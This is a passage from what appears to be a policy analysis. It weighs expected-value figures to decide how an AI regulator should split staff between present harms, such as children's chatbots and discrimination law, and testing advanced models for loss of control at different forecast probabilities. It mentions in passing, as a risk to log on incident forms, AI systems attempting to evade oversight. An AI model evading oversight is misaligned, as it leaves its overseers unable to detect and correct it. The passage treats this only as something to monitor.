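| Test chatbots that children use | 10 | 0 | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Build testing methods that serve both aims | 7 | 60 | 7.6 | **13** | 37 |
| Test the most capable models for loss of control | 0 | 100 | 1 | 10 | **50** |

Each expected total is the good done in any case, plus the extra good done if advanced AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it does. With these figures, testing children's chatbots is best if that chance is below 5%, the shared methods are best between 5% and 17.5%, and work on loss of control is best above that. The working distribution puts the chance of arrival by 2031 at 20%. At that level, the shared methods score 19 and work on loss of control scores 20, which is too close to favor either.

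The ranking depends just as much on the figures for extra good, which nobody can measure. If those figures are ten times too high, work on loss of control scores only 5 even at a 50% chance of arrival, while the children's chatbots and the shared methods score 10 each. A critic who accepts an early date can therefore still reasonably assign the team to protecting children if they doubt that tests for loss of control would prevent much harm.

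### From 1% to 10% to 50%

If transformative AI has a 1% chance of arriving, work that helps only if it arrives has to do 100 times as much good in that case to match work on present harms. At 10% it has to do 10 times as much, and at 50% twice as much.

If the estimate is 1%, present harms should usually determine how an agency assigns its staff. Officials can still prepare for future risks through small additions to measures they want anyway, such as a question on the incident form about attempts to evade oversight. A few specialists would also be worth employing, because an agency with none could not tell whether the estimate had become too low.

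At 10%, new money should go first to measures that serve both aims, since they are useful even if the forecast is wrong. An agency should also keep a small team working on loss of control, and not reassign its members whenever a more visible problem appears. Without that protection, urgent complaints about existing products would probably take up all the team's time.

If the probability is 50%, preparing for transformative AI becomes a main task, and relying on spare staff for it would be reckless. Some slow projects to address present harms also lose value, because the technology they regulate may change before they finish. But enforcing discrimination law is still required, because a person's right to fair treatment does not depend on a forecast. Anyone who accepts AlgorithmWatch's view of rights should therefore set aside enough staff to enforce that law before comparing total harms to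 assign the rest.

The probability used to weigh a piece of work has to be the chance that transformative AI arrives while the work is still useful. Under the working distribution, a test that will be obsolete after 2031 has a 20% chance of being needed for transformative AI, while a law guaranteeing testers access to models until 2038 has a 50% chance. An official could use both figures in the same budget.
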